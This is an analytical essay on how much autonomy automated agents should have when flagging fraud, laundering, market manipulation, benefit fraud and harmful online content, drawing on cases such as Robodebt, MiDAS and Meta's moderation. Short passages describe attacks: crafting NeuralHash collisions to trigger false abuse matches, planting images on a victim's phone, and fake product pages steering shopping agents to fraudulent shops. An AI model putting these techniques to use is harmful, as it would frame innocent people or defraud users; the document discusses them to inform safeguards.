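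A bank can ask the cardholder to approve the payment on her phone, which is better than declining it. She knows whether she is buying the shoes, so she has the independent evidence that the Patriot crew lacked. EU rules call this strong customer authentication and require at least two proofs of identity, such as a PIN and possession of a particular phone. The EBA and ECB report that card fraud rates were about seventeen times higher when the recipient was outside the European Economic Area, where the check may not be required, than for domestic payments. Other differences between these payments could explain part of that gap.

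### When the owner makes the payment herself

Asking the account owner to confirm a payment fails when a fraudster has already persuaded her to make it. A caller claiming to be from her bank might tell her that thieves are emptying her account and that she must move her savings to a "safe" one. She passes every identity check because she is the one making the payment. If the bank asks whether she is sure, she says yes, perhaps while the caller tells her what to answer.

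This is now the main kind of fraud in bank transfers. According to the EBA and ECB, transfers made by deceived payers accounted for 74% of the value of fraudulent credit transfers in 2024, up from 65% a year earlier. Customers bore about 85% of the losses from credit-transfer fraud, which the EBA (2025) attributes mainly to such scams. Only about one credit transfer in 50,000 is fraudulent, so a bank that stopped every large payment to a new recipient would mostly stop legitimate payments, such as house deposits and builders' bills.

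A short delay gives the customer's bank time to find evidence from sources the scammer doesn't control. The receiving bank could report, for instance, that the "safe" account is a week old and has taken payments from eleven strangers. Since 30 October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a payment for up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that someone other than the payer is acting dishonestly. The bank has to use the time to contact the customer or somebody else, such as the police. It must also tell the customer about the delay and cover any interest or charges that result.

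Singapore has gone further for victims who refuse to believe the warning. A law in force since July 2025 lets the police order banks to restrict their transactions for 30 days at a time. A police officer decides each case individually, after other attempts to persuade the person have failed. It would be hard to justify giving an agent the same power, because the person affected may be an adult who knows what she is doing with her money.

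An agent could start the British kind of hold by itself when several specific warning signs appear together. But a person should call the customer, and someone should be available quickly, because a customer could lose a flat during a four-day delay.

### Recognising an AI agent that has permission to pay

A shop's software may mistake an AI agent shopping for its user for an attack, because fraudsters also use automated programs to test stolen card numbers. Several payment companies have published ways to distinguish legitimate shopping agents from these programs.

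Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, gives a registered agent its own payment token instead of the card number. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, from October 2025, has the agent sign its request to the shop with a secret key. The shop checks the signature against a public key in a directory. The signature covers the shop's address and the time, so a thief who copies it can't use it elsewhere.

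Other protocols record what the user has allowed. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, from September 2025, the user signs a "mandate". She can sign the exact basket and price if she is present, or sign conditions in advance if she wants the agent to act later, such as two concert tickets for no more than $200. The Agentic Commerce Protocol that OpenAI and Stripe released the same month uses a payment token that works only for one seller and up to a set amount. Google's Universal Commerce Protocol, released in January 2026, covers the rest of the purchase and can carry the Agent Payments Protocol's mandates. Mastercard followed in March 2026 with Verifiable Intent, another signed record of the user's instructions.

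A payment above a signed limit is about as clear a target as an oversized order on a stock exchange, and software can reject it without asking anyone. A valid signature identifies the agent and the user's limits, but it doesn't rule out fraud. A false product page could have led the agent to a fraudulent shop, or a scammer could have talked the user into signing. Many honest agents and shops haven't adopted any of these protocols, so a missing signature doesn't prove fraud, and treating it as hostile would repeat the mistake that Gettysburg's crew made with friendly jets.

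### Money laundering and the 90 to 95% figure

Money laundering means hiding where criminal money came from, and nearly every payment involved can look ordinary. Banks search for it by checking transactions against rules. *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* (2022) describes a bank that uses 70 to 100 of them. A rule might flag repeated cash deposits just below $10,000, because American banks must report larger cash transactions and launderers split up deposits to avoid being reported. Each match creates an alert, and an investigator either dismisses it or sends a suspicious activity report to the authorities.

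People in the industry often say that 90 to 95% of these alerts are false positives, but nobody appears to have published measurements that establish this figure. Furst, in *End the False Positive Alerts Plague in Anti-Money Laundering (AML) Systems*, credits it to a report by the accountancy firm PwC. *Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs* (2021) gives 95 to 98%, and *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (2022) gives over 98% in some cases. Both figures come from earlier publications. For *The Future of Transaction Monitoring*, Redhead (2021) collected industry figures and interviewed people in compliance and law enforcement. He arrived at a range of about 70 to 95% and warned that the data is hard to collate.

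The closest thing to a primary source is the Bank Policy Institute's survey of 19 banks. In 2017 these banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed just over 640,000 reports, or one for every 25 alerts. If each report came from a different alert, 96% of the alerts led to no report. The real share is lower if investigators combined several alerts into one report. The institute's members also want lighter rules, so they have a reason to publicise wasted work.

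None of these figures strictly measures false positives, because an investigator may dismiss real laundering or report an innocent customer, and the bank seldom finds out. At the surveyed banks that kept track, law enforcement followed up a median of 4% of reports. A specialist told Redhead that a fraud victim rings the bank, but "launderers don't leave a calling card". So the bank can't ask somebody who knows whether each decision was correct, as the company with 2,000 databases did with its matches.

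Secrecy makes mistakes even harder to correct. *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* notes that banks may not disclose information about alarms. If an agent froze a customer's account because of an alarm, the customer might never learn which payment triggered it, and so couldn't explain that the payment was, for example, an inheritance.

Automation could also just produce more reports. American institutions filed 4.7 million of them in the 2024 fiscal year, according to the ABA Banking Journal. Richards, an anti-money-laundering practitioner quoted by Thomson Reuters, expects AI agents to lead to more reports, but "not necessarily better" ones. Alerts from bank staff who have met the customer seem to be much better evidence than software alerts. Redhead estimates that 50 to 60% of staff alerts lead to a report, compared with 2 to 10% of automatic ones.

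The most plausible job for an agent acting alone is to close alerts. *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* describes a bank testing a model that scored alerts from its simpler rules between 1 and 100 and automatically closed those with the lowest scores. A separate team evaluated the closed alerts. This agent's proper targets are harmless alerts, so a false positive is a real laundering case that it closes. The evaluation team can catch some of these, but like everyone else it has trouble establishing which cases are really laundering. It would be sensible to cap how many alerts the agent can close each day, but not how many are generated, since Redhead describes US authorities fining banks for limiting alerts to the number their staff could handle.

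### Orders that a trader never meant to fill

Spoofing is a form of market manipulation that depends on intent. American law defines it as placing an order with the intent to cancel it before it is executed. For example, a trader who wants to buy cheaply places large orders to sell. The price falls because others think a big seller has arrived. He then buys at the lower price and cancels the large orders before anyone accepts them.

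Honest traders also cancel most of their orders, as prices change. An exchange can record every order to the microsecond, but the records don't show what the trader intended when he placed it. Patterns of orders can still be strong evidence of intent. In 2015, Michael Coscia became the first person convicted under the American spoofing law. On one exchange, 36% of his small orders were filled, but only 0.08% of his large ones. The programmer who wrote his trading software told the jury that Coscia wanted the large orders to work as decoys. A monitoring agent would not have had that testimony while the trading was going on.

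Exchanges can automatically enforce some limits without judging a trader's intent. EU rules require trading venues to limit how many orders a trader may send for each completed trade. An agent could enforce that ratio on its own, as it would a limit on order size. It could also send suspicious patterns to investigators, but the ratio is an unreliable sign of manipulation, since a trader may exceed it because of a faulty program and a patient manipulator can stay below it.

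### Fraud inferred from averages in Michigan and Australia

Two governments used computers to infer that people receiving benefits owed money, and the results show the risk of using an untested target profile.

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a system called MiDAS in October 2013. It looked for differences between what claimants and employers had reported, and sometimes spread a worker's earnings evenly over a quarter. When it found a difference, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account that the person no longer checked. If the claimant didn't reply within ten days, the system could find them guilty of fraud. The penalty could be four times the alleged overpayment, and the state took money from people's wages and tax refunds.

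The agency later reviewed 22,427 fraud findings that MiDAS had made without human involvement and found that 93% were wrong. Among about 31,000 findings that involved an employee, the error rate was reportedly 44%. Human involvement seems to have reduced errors, though the cases may have differed, and a 44% error rate is still too high for it to be an adequate safeguard. Michigan refunded about $21 million. In 2022 the state's supreme court allowed victims to seek damages, and the state agreed to pay another $20 million to settle their case.

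Australia's Robodebt scheme began in 2015 and soon ran largely without staff. It took a person's annual income from the tax office and divided it evenly among the year's 26 fortnights. A student might claim benefits for six months while earning nothing, then find a job and earn A$26,000 in the other six. The average is A$1,000 a fortnight, so the student would appear to have hidden that much income in every fortnight on benefits. The government expected people to disprove such debts, sometimes with payslips from years before.

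The government raised about A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts against some 433,000 people and collected A$751 million from around 381,000 of them. In early 2017 it acknowledged that about 20% of those who received the first letters owed nothing. Many others owed less than the government claimed or gave up looking for payslips, so 20% isn't the error rate for the whole scheme. In 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt based on averaging alone had no legal basis. It repaid the money and cancelled the remaining debts, and a settlement approved in 2021 added A$112 million. A royal commission condemned the scheme in 2023. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

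In both cases the profile measured something easy to calculate instead of what the person had earned in a given week or fortnight and, for fraud, whether they had lied about it. Both schemes also treated a failure to reply as an admission. Officials could have discovered how unreliable MiDAS was by checking 50 of its automatic findings by hand, since they could have expected about 46 to be wrong.

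Comparing income records is still a reasonable way to decide whom to contact. An agent could ask the employer for the date of each payment and close the case if the dates match the claim. A person should make any finding of fraud, because an accusation of fraud includes dishonesty, which payroll data doesn't show.

### What the law says about automated decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions like these. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. In contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated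 decisions must include its own suitable safeguards, and the regulation's preamble gives fraud monitoring as an example of what such a law may cover.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for firms to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign off what a computer recommends. The case concerned SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, which had given a lender a score for a woman who was then refused a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. An AI agent's recommendation to freeze an account could also count as an automated decision if staff nearly always agree with the agent.

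Whether Article 22 applies depends on how seriously a decision affects someone, regardless of how clearly the target can be identified. Declining one grocery payment probably falls outside it, however poor the scoring, while stopping someone's benefits probably falls within it even if the system is never wrong. A company could therefore satisfy all five conditions and still owe the customer a human review. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed looser wording that would make it easier to justify automated decisions under a contract.

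### A verdict for each class

| Target class | Main condition it fails | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| An order above a fixed price, size or credit limit | None | The agent can reject it alone, if limits also cover running totals |
| An AI agent's payment outside its user's signed limits | None | The agent can reject it alone |
| A listed cryptocurrency address | Hard to plant, because anyone can send money from it to a bystander | The agent can block outgoing payments alone, using the current list, but should refer unsolicited receipts |
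| A name that resembles a sanctioned person's | Recognisable, because people share names | The agent can pause the payment and compare other details, but a person should decide on a freeze |
| A card payment that may be stolen | Few protected objects, because honest payments vastly outnumber frauds | The agent should ask the cardholder first, and decline alone only when the score is very high or she can't confirm |
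| A payment its owner was tricked into making | Recognisable, because the real owner approves it | The agent can start a short hold on specific evidence, but a person should contact the owner |
| Money laundering | Recognisable, because banks rarely learn the truth | The agent can gather evidence and close low-risk alerts that a team samples, but shouldn't freeze accounts |
| Market manipulation | Target by nature, because the offence lies in the intent | The agent can enforce order limits and alert investigators, but shouldn't accuse anyone |
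| Benefit fraud inferred from income records | Recognisable, because averages hide when people earned the money | The agent can request better records and clear people, but shouldn't impose a debt or penalty |

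## Does the rule work for content moderation?

Facebook and Instagram users publish hundreds of billions of items every quarter, far more than any team of moderators could check. Platforms therefore let software remove many posts without a human decision. As in finance, the easiest targets to identify are copies of something on a list, and the hardest are those that depend on what somebody meant. Moderation is also difficult because people often disagree about whether a post breaks the rules.

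### Copies of known child-abuse images

Platforms look for known child-abuse images by comparing uploads with a list of digital fingerprints, or hashes. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American organisation that also receives platforms' reports of abuse, keeps one such list. Its analysts examine each image before adding its hash. Platforms need only the hash, so they don't have to store the image.

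Saving a picture at slightly lower quality would defeat the exact hashes that antivirus programs use. Platforms mostly use perceptual hashes instead, which change little when the picture changes little. PDQ, a method that Facebook released in 2019, works roughly like this:

1. The software shrinks the picture to a small grey square, which discards colour and fine detail.
2. It takes 256 measurements of the broad patterns of light and dark in the square.
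3. It turns each measurement into a 1 if it is above the middle value and a 0 if it is below.
4. It counts how many of the 256 digits differ from each hash on the list. Facebook suggested treating 31 or fewer differences as a match.

Two unrelated pictures usually differ in about 128 digits, so they are very unlikely to match by chance. Allowing more differences would catch more cropped or filtered copies, but also more unrelated pictures.

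Microsoft's PhotoDNA, the most widely used tool, also tolerates small changes. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) gives an estimate, based on testing, of no more than one false positive in 50 billion. Microsoft scanned 9.6 billion items in 2024 and identified just over 26,000 as child-abuse material, or fewer than three in a million. Although proper targets are that rare, a tool with that error rate, scanning as many items each year, would match an innocent picture by chance only about once every five years.

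In practice, hash matching makes more errors than chance resemblance between images is likely to produce. According to the European Commission, Google's reviewers did not confirm 10 of the 1,834 items that its hash matching flagged in 2024, or 0.54%. Most of these errors probably came from doubtful entries on the hash list or from reviewers who judged an image differently.

Somebody can also create a false match on purpose. In August 2021 Apple announced that it would check photos with a perceptual hash called NeuralHash. Within two weeks, researchers had extracted the program from Apple's software and made a patch of grey noise with the same hash as a photograph of a dog. An attacker who knew the hash of a listed image could alter a harmless picture to match it and send it to a victim. Apple had planned further checks, including human review, and dropped the whole plan in 2022. A person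 who looked at the flagged picture would notice the trick, so such collisions matter most when there is no human review.

It may be easier to plant a genuine abuse image on someone's phone. Some messaging apps save every picture they receive, and the phone may then copy it to the owner's cloud storage. Deleting the image is right however it got there. Closing the account or reporting its owner targets the person rather than the image, and a match doesn't show whether she wanted the image.

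### One wrong entry on a list

As with malware, a match is only as reliable as the list it comes from. NCMEC's list seems very accurate. The company Concentrix audited it and confirmed 99.99% of the images and videos it reviewed. Platforms also compile their own lists for less clear-cut material, and a mistake on one of these led to the case in the Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022). Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, set up the Oversight Board to review its moderation decisions.

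In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon that imitated the crest of the national police. It showed three officers beating someone on the ground. A reviewer mistakenly added the cartoon to Meta's list for criminal organisations, and in January 2022 Meta's software removed the user's post. It also removed other people's copies. Of the 215 users who appealed, 210 won, but the cartoon stayed on the list and the software kept treating it as a violation.

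Two safeguards failed. Meta requires two reviewers to agree before an image goes on that list. The successful appeals also triggered an alert to Meta's engineers, but a month later nobody had reviewed the entry. Meta took the cartoon off the list, restored the remaining posts and cancelled the users' penalties only after the Oversight Board chose the case.

The software recognised the cartoon correctly every time. When a moderator misjudges a list entry rather than a single post, every copy is wrongly removed, including copies from years earlier. The Board recommended that Meta review an entry again when appeals against it often succeed, with a limit on how long Meta may take to remove it. Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* describes early tests of a "hygiene sweep" that uses appeals to find false positives. An agent's permission could go further and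 require an entry to be suspended automatically, for instance once five of the first ten appeals against it succeed.

### New images and a father's photographs

A fingerprint match links an upload to a particular abuse image that somebody has already examined. Newly made images aren't on any list of fingerprints, so platforms look for them with a classifier trained on labelled examples. Each classifier match is a new estimate of what an image shows, made when nobody has examined it.

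Thorn, an American non-profit that makes a classifier for detecting abuse images, indicates that users can set it to 99% precision, which the European Commission equates with a 0.1% false positive rate. These are different measures, and a classifier with that false positive rate would reach 99% precision only where abuse images were fairly common. If a platform ran the classifier on Microsoft's 9.6 billion items, 26,000 of which were proper targets, a 0.1% false positive rate would produce about 9.6 million false alarms, or about 370 for every proper target. Microsoft's count probably leaves out many new images, but even with ten times as many targets, there would be about 37 false alarms for each.

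A platform can improve on this by raising the threshold or by scanning only accounts that already look suspicious. Yubo, a social app popular with teenagers, reported to the European Commission that moderators took no action on 13% of all cases flagged for new images or grooming in 2024, down from 20% in 2023. Yubo's error rate was about 24 times Google's rate for known images, although the two companies run very different services.

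A classifier can't observe why a photograph was taken, as a case that The New York Times reported in 2022 shows. In February 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his young son's swollen genitals because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video appointment. His phone copied the photographs to Google, whose software flagged them. Google reported him and closed his account, and he lost his email, contacts, family photos and phone number. The police investigated and found no crime, but Google refused to restore the account.

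The photographs were innocent because the nurse had asked for them, but nothing in the images showed that. Google's procedure included human review, but a reviewer who sees only the image has little more evidence than the classifier. The police could examine the family's messages. A platform could get some of the same evidence by asking the account holder for an explanation before closing the account, though a real abuser could invent one.

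Fingerprints may also catch a shrinking share of abuse images as AI makes new ones easier to produce. Euronews' *‘Infinite violations’* (2026) reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, identified more than 8,000 AI-generated images and videos in 2025, 14% more than the year before. Each new image or video has to be judged afresh until somebody adds its fingerprint to a list.

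### Grooming and the EU's rules on private messages

Grooming means winning a child's trust in order to abuse them. Software estimates how likely it is from patterns in a conversation and in the platform's data about the participants, such as a large age difference. Yubo told the European Commission that moderators confirmed 87% of the conversations its software flagged. Many warning signs also appear in innocent conversations. "Don't tell your mum" could come from an abuser or from an uncle planning a birthday party. The early messages may also contain no sign of what the adult will ask for a month later.

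EU privacy law normally protects private messages from scanning. A temporary exception lapsed on 3 April 2026 because the European Parliament and the member states couldn't agree on how to extend it. They adopted a replacement in July, the *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). According to *The Chat Control 1.0 saga* by EDRi, a European digital rights network, it applies from 31 July 2026 until 3 April 2028. Scanning is voluntary, and the exception doesn't cover end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read.

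The regulation treats known images differently from new images and grooming. In March, the European Parliament supported a stricter version, set out in its *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive*.

| Target class | Rule since 31 July 2026 | Parliament's position in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Known images | Platforms may scan for them, and needn't have a person confirm each match before reporting it | Platforms could scan for them generally |
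| New images | Platforms may scan for them, but a person must confirm each one before a report | Platforms could look only in specific cases that somebody had reported |
| Grooming | Same as for new images | Same as for new images |

The current rule resembles granting autonomy by class of target. Software may report material by itself if it is a copy of something people have already verified, but not if it needs a new judgement. A rule based on severity alone would favour automatic reporting of new images, because a new image may show a child who is still in danger, while some known images have circulated for years. The regulation still requires human oversight of the whole process.

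The official error figures don't show how well this works. Meta reported an error rate of 0.12% for 2024, based on the roughly 1,800 of 1.5 million items it restored after appeals. That method misses every wrongly accused user who didn't appeal or whose appeal failed. Germany's federal police found that about 48% of the roughly 206,000 reports they received through NCMEC in 2024 described nothing criminal under German law. Their figure combines all three target classes and reflects differences between national laws, so it isn't an error rate for the software either.

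The European Commission concluded that the data were insufficient to determine whether the scanning was proportionate, but saw no indication that it wasn't. Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against the scanning, argues in his *Chat control evaluation report* that such poor data can't justify making it permanent. The new regulation again requires platforms to report the error rate of each technology. Under the old one, they gave combined figures instead.

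### Copyright filters and the EU court

YouTube's Content ID compares uploads with music and films that copyright owners have supplied. It can recognise a song in the background of a holiday video, but that doesn't show that the video is unlawful. The uploader may have a licence, or the law may allow the clip as quotation or parody. Content ID made more than 720 million claims in the first half of 2021. Uploaders disputed fewer than 1% of them but won about 60% of those disputes, overturning some 2.2 million claims. The low dispute rate could mean that most claims were correct, or that many people didn't bother to dispute them.

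Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive can make large platforms liable for what users upload unless they try to keep out works that their owners have identified. Poland asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) to annul the key parts, arguing that automatic filters would block lawful speech. The court rejected the challenge on 26 April 2022 (case C-401/19). The IPKat's *What does the CJEU judgment in the Polish challenge to Article 17* (2022) notes that the court saw no valid alternative to automatic filtering at that time.

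But the court also restricted the filters. The judgment, excerpted in IPPT's *CJEU* (2022), repeats a principle from an earlier case that a filter would be incompatible with freedom of expression if it "might not distinguish adequately between unlawful content and lawful content" and could therefore block lawful uploads. This is partly because copyright exceptions differ between countries, and a work may be free to use in one country but not another. The court added that the law can't require a platform to block an upload if the platform would have to make an independent legal assessment to find it unlawful. The directive also requires human review when a user complains.

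EU law on upload filters already comes close to granting autonomy by target class. Whether a platform may block uploads automatically depends on how well its filter separates unlawful uploads from lawful ones, and the CJEU made no exception for works whose owners would lose a lot of money. EDRi's *What happens next with upload filters in the EU* interprets the ruling as limiting filters to clear infringements. However, the judgment doesn't set an acceptable error rate, so a platform can't use it to determine whether a filter with 99% precision is good enough.

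Germany's 2021 law turns the idea into something closer to a target profile. It presumes that an upload is lawful if it uses less than half of a work, combines it with other material, and either uses only a very short excerpt or is marked by the uploader as legally permitted. For non-commercial use, "very short" means up to 15 seconds of film or music, 160 characters of text or 125 kilobytes of a picture. The platform must normally leave such an upload online while it handles a complaint. Software can measure 15 seconds exactly, but the rule will sometimes let through an infringing clip. German lawmakers accepted those false negatives to protect quotation and parody.

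### Terrorist videos and evidence of war crimes

After a gunman livestreamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019, Facebook removed 1.5 million copies of the video in 24 hours, 1.2 million of them during upload. It found more than 800 visibly different versions, so platforms need to detect near-matches as well as exact copies. But news programmes also showed parts of the footage, and fingerprint matching can't determine whether a copy was posted by a journalist or by someone who supported the attack.

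Several platforms, including Meta (CDT, 2022), share fingerprints of terrorist material through an industry body, the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism. Sharing lets a small platform use a larger company's work, but it could also spread an error like the Colombian one to companies that never looked at the original image and don't receive the appeals against it.

The risk is greater when a classifier looks for violence that isn't on a list. In 2017 YouTube began using machine learning to find extremist videos and soon removed thousands that Syrians had posted to document attacks on civilians. Many showed the same weapons, flags and bodies as propaganda. Human Rights Watch later checked 5,396 pieces of online content cited in its reports on various conflicts and found that 619 (11%) were no longer available. It couldn't establish who had removed each one or why.

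A video can be both propaganda and evidence. In 2017 the International Criminal Court relied heavily on videos of killings posted on social media when it issued an arrest warrant for Mahmoud al-Werfalli, a Libyan commander. One could reasonably want to hide such videos from most viewers but keep them available to investigators.

An agent should therefore hide suspected terrorist material rather than destroy it. EU rules on terrorist content already follow part of this approach. A platform must remove material within an hour of an official order but keep a copy for six months, and the rules protect posts that share it for journalism, research, education or art. Six months may be too short for a war crimes investigation, which can start years after the event. Some of the Syrians who filmed attacks have also died or lost their accounts, so they can't appeal if a platform wrongly removes their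 videos.

Words can be just as ambiguous. In a 2024 opinion, the Oversight Board reported that the Arabic word "shaheed", usually translated as "martyr", led to more removals on Meta's platforms than any other word or phrase. Meta treated the word as praise whenever a post applied it to someone on the company's list of dangerous people. Arabic speakers also use it to report deaths neutrally and to refer to people who die in accidents.

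### How much do people disagree about hate speech?

Researchers often measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if people agree completely and 0 if they agree no more than they would by chance. Ross, Rist and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, asked people to rate German tweets about refugees and found values between 0.18 and 0.29. Giving some of them a definition of hate speech didn't make the ratings more reliable. In *Ex Machina* (2017), Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon reported a value of 0.45 for personal attacks in Wikipedia discussions, which is higher but still low.

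For *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) had people sort nearly 25,000 tweets containing words from a list of hateful terms. A majority of the judges labelled about 5% of the tweets hate speech, but all the judges did so for only 1.3%. The word list was therefore a poor target profile, and at least one judge disagreed about roughly three quarters of the tweets that the majority labelled hate speech.

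Some of this disagreement comes from missing context. A slur may be an insult from a stranger, a joke between friends, or part of a complaint by the person it was aimed at. "I know where you live" may be a threat or a reply to someone giving directions to a party at their home. More information about the people involved would settle such cases, but not a dispute over what counts as hateful. Labels this inconsistent couldn't show that an agent is 99.5% accurate.

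Majority votes can hide disagreement among reviewers. For *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (2021), Gordon, Zhou and colleagues re-examined a classifier for toxic comments. It scored 0.95 against majority labels, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, but only 0.73 against individual people's settled opinions. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that Meta may also combine labels, with two people labeling a sample and a third deciding if they disagree, so a post that reviewers condemned two to one gets the same label as one they all condemned.

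Language models can use context that older classifiers missed. Meta reported in *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) that these models were beginning to outperform people in "select policy areas", but it didn't list the areas or publish the test results. It also reported using them to take clearly harmless posts out of the review queue, which gives reviewers more time for the doubtful ones. This is a sensible use of an agent even if hate speech is too ambiguous for automatic removal.

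Models also disagree with one another. For *Model-Dependent Moderation* (2025), Fasching and Lelkes gave more than 1.3 million made-up sentences about 125 groups of people to seven systems, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Mistral. The systems often gave different verdicts on the same sentence, and the differences were larger for some groups than for others. A platform could therefore change its verdicts by switching models. Newer models may disagree less, but even if a model applied a definition perfectly, somebody would still have to choose the definition.

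The choice is easier when it affects only one person. A user can tell an agent to hide comments on her own page that contain certain insults. She decides what counts as a proper target, as the inbox owner does with newsletters, and a mistake doesn't silence anyone elsewhere on the platform.

### Did Meta choose by severity or by clarity?

On 7 January 2025 Meta said it would stop using automatic filters to look for every kind of violation. It would keep them for illegal and severe violations, such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation, drugs, fraud and scams, and wait for somebody to report a post for less severe ones. Mark Zuckerberg, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation*, added that the filters would "require much higher confidence before taking down content".

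Meta seems to have used severity to decide which classes its filters still cover. These include terrorism and fraud, although both can be very hard to recognise. Clarity affected how the filters work within each class. Meta turned off systems that made too many mistakes, raised thresholds and sometimes required several layers of review. It had estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 might have been wrong, not counting its action against large spam attacks. It was removing millions of items a day at the time.

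Meta says its mistakes in the United States had fallen by half by the end of March 2025, and its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reports a drop of more than 75% by that summer. Part of the reason is that Meta removed much less. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that Facebook acted on 3.4 million hateful items in the first quarter of 2025, the fewest since 2018. Meta found only small increases in bullying and violent content on Facebook in that quarter. It didn't report how many more people saw hate speech as a result of its filters no longer screening for it.

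Worldwide precision was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, according to Social Media Today. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives figures of about 91% for Facebook and 92% for Instagram at the end of June 2026. The same report credits language models with finding more of the nudity that Facebook's systems had missed. These averages combine many kinds of violation, so they don't show whether removals for terrorism are more accurate than removals for nudity.

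Meta also reports its mistakes as a share of all posts, which makes them look much rarer. Its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) states that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted. Almost one removal in ten could still be wrong, because the great majority of posts break no rules. Nightingale, in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes*, reports more than 36.5 million wrongly removed items on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025. In the following quarter, a bug briefly more than doubled the number of false positives, the kind of fault that a cap on removals would contain.

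A reasonable argument for choosing by severity is that, under the cost rule, an agent needs less certainty before it acts when missing a target would do more harm. But severity can also make a false positive more harmful. Losing a joke to a mistaken bullying filter is annoying, whereas someone falsely accused of child abuse can lose their friends or job. If both harms are ten times greater, the required certainty stays the same.

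Complaints about wrongful account bans show this problem. In the BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police* (August 2025), users described losing accounts after Meta wrongly accused them of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. More than 500 people had contacted the BBC about bans, and tens of thousands had complained worldwide. The OECD's *Meta's AI Moderation Wrongly Bans Thousands of Instagram and Facebook Users* (2025), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, reports that Meta admitted some errors but denied a widespread problem, and that it reversed some bans after journalists asked about them.

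Nobody outside Meta knows the error rate for these bans. People who were wrongly banned are more likely to contact a journalist than people who were rightly banned, and Meta's precision figures measure removed content rather than closed accounts. The Oversight Board took its first case on account closures in early 2026, but Digital Rights Foundation's *Board to Review for First Time Meta Approach to Disabling Accounts* (2026) says the case concerns repeated threats and harassment, so it doesn't test the disputed child-exploitation bans.

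### Who decides an appeal?

The EU's Digital Services Act lets platforms remove posts automatically, but when a user complains about a removal or a closed account, qualified staff must supervise the decision on the complaint, and the platform may not reach it "solely on the basis of automated means". This requirement has applied to the largest platforms since 2023 and to others, except small companies, since February 2024. Platforms must also tell users when software made the original decision, and publish indicators of the software's accuracy.

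This protection doesn't depend on how clear the target is. A user whose upload matched a known abuse image has the same right as one whose joke looked hateful. That seems wise, because platforms often learn from appeals that a list entry is wrong, and because users can supply evidence the software never had, such as a nurse's message. An appeal works only if the reviewer considers that evidence and the platform corrects the cause of the error. In the Colombian case, people decided the appeals, nearly always correctly, but the cartoon remained on the list.

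### What a moderation agent could do alone

| Target class | Main weakness | What the agent could do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of known child-abuse images | Somebody may have planted the image or listed it by mistake | Remove and report matches from an audited list, but leave closing the account to a person |
| New child-abuse images | Innocent family or medical photographs can look similar, and proper targets are very rare | Hide the image and send it to a trained reviewer, but not report the user or close the account |
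| Grooming | It depends on intent and develops over time | Warn the child and briefly restrict messages from a suspicious stranger, while a person decides whether to report |
| Copyright matches | A recognised work may be there lawfully | Block complete copies when nobody claims a licence or exception, but leave short extracts up until a person decides |
| Terrorist material | Journalists and investigators use the same footage | Hide copies of verified propaganda and preserve them, but refer unfamiliar footage of violence to a person |
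| Hate speech and harassment | People disagree about the definition, and context can reverse the meaning | Apply filters that a user has chosen for her own page and sort reports for moderators, but not remove posts for everyone |

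## Is an unambiguous target enough to let an agent act alone?

Spam filters hide billions of messages a day without asking anyone, although many of their targets are unclear. The same newsletter can be junk to one subscriber and welcome to another. If software could act alone only on clear targets, a spam filter would have to ask the user about every doubtful message. Few people want that, because they can usually still find a misfiled message in the junk folder.

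### How accurate are spam filters?

Răileanu and Luca (2026), in *VBSpam email security comparative review*, tested eleven email security products over 16 days in May 2026 for Virus Bulletin, a company that compares security software. Nine blocked none of the 1,177 legitimate messages and caught between 99.4% and 99.99% of the spam. The worst, the open-source program Rspamd, blocked 3.3% of the legitimate messages and caught only 68% of the spam.

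These results probably make the task look easier than it is. Makers of other products took the test but kept their results private. Most of the spam came from Project Honey Pot, which collects mail sent to addresses that no real person uses, so there was little doubt that it was spam. The test included only 53 newsletters, and one filter wrongly blocked two of them. A filter that made no mistakes on 1,177 messages could still have an actual false positive rate of up to about 0.25%. At that rate, somebody who receives 50 legitimate messages a day would lose one roughly every eight days, which would be intolerable if the filter destroyed the messages it blocked.

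Accuracy can also change quickly. The email security product Coro missed about one spam message in 400 in Virus Bulletin's *VBSpam email security comparative review* (2025), one in 14 in the March 2026 review and fewer than one in 1,000 that May. Permission to act alone based on one quarter's figures could be out of date by the next quarter.

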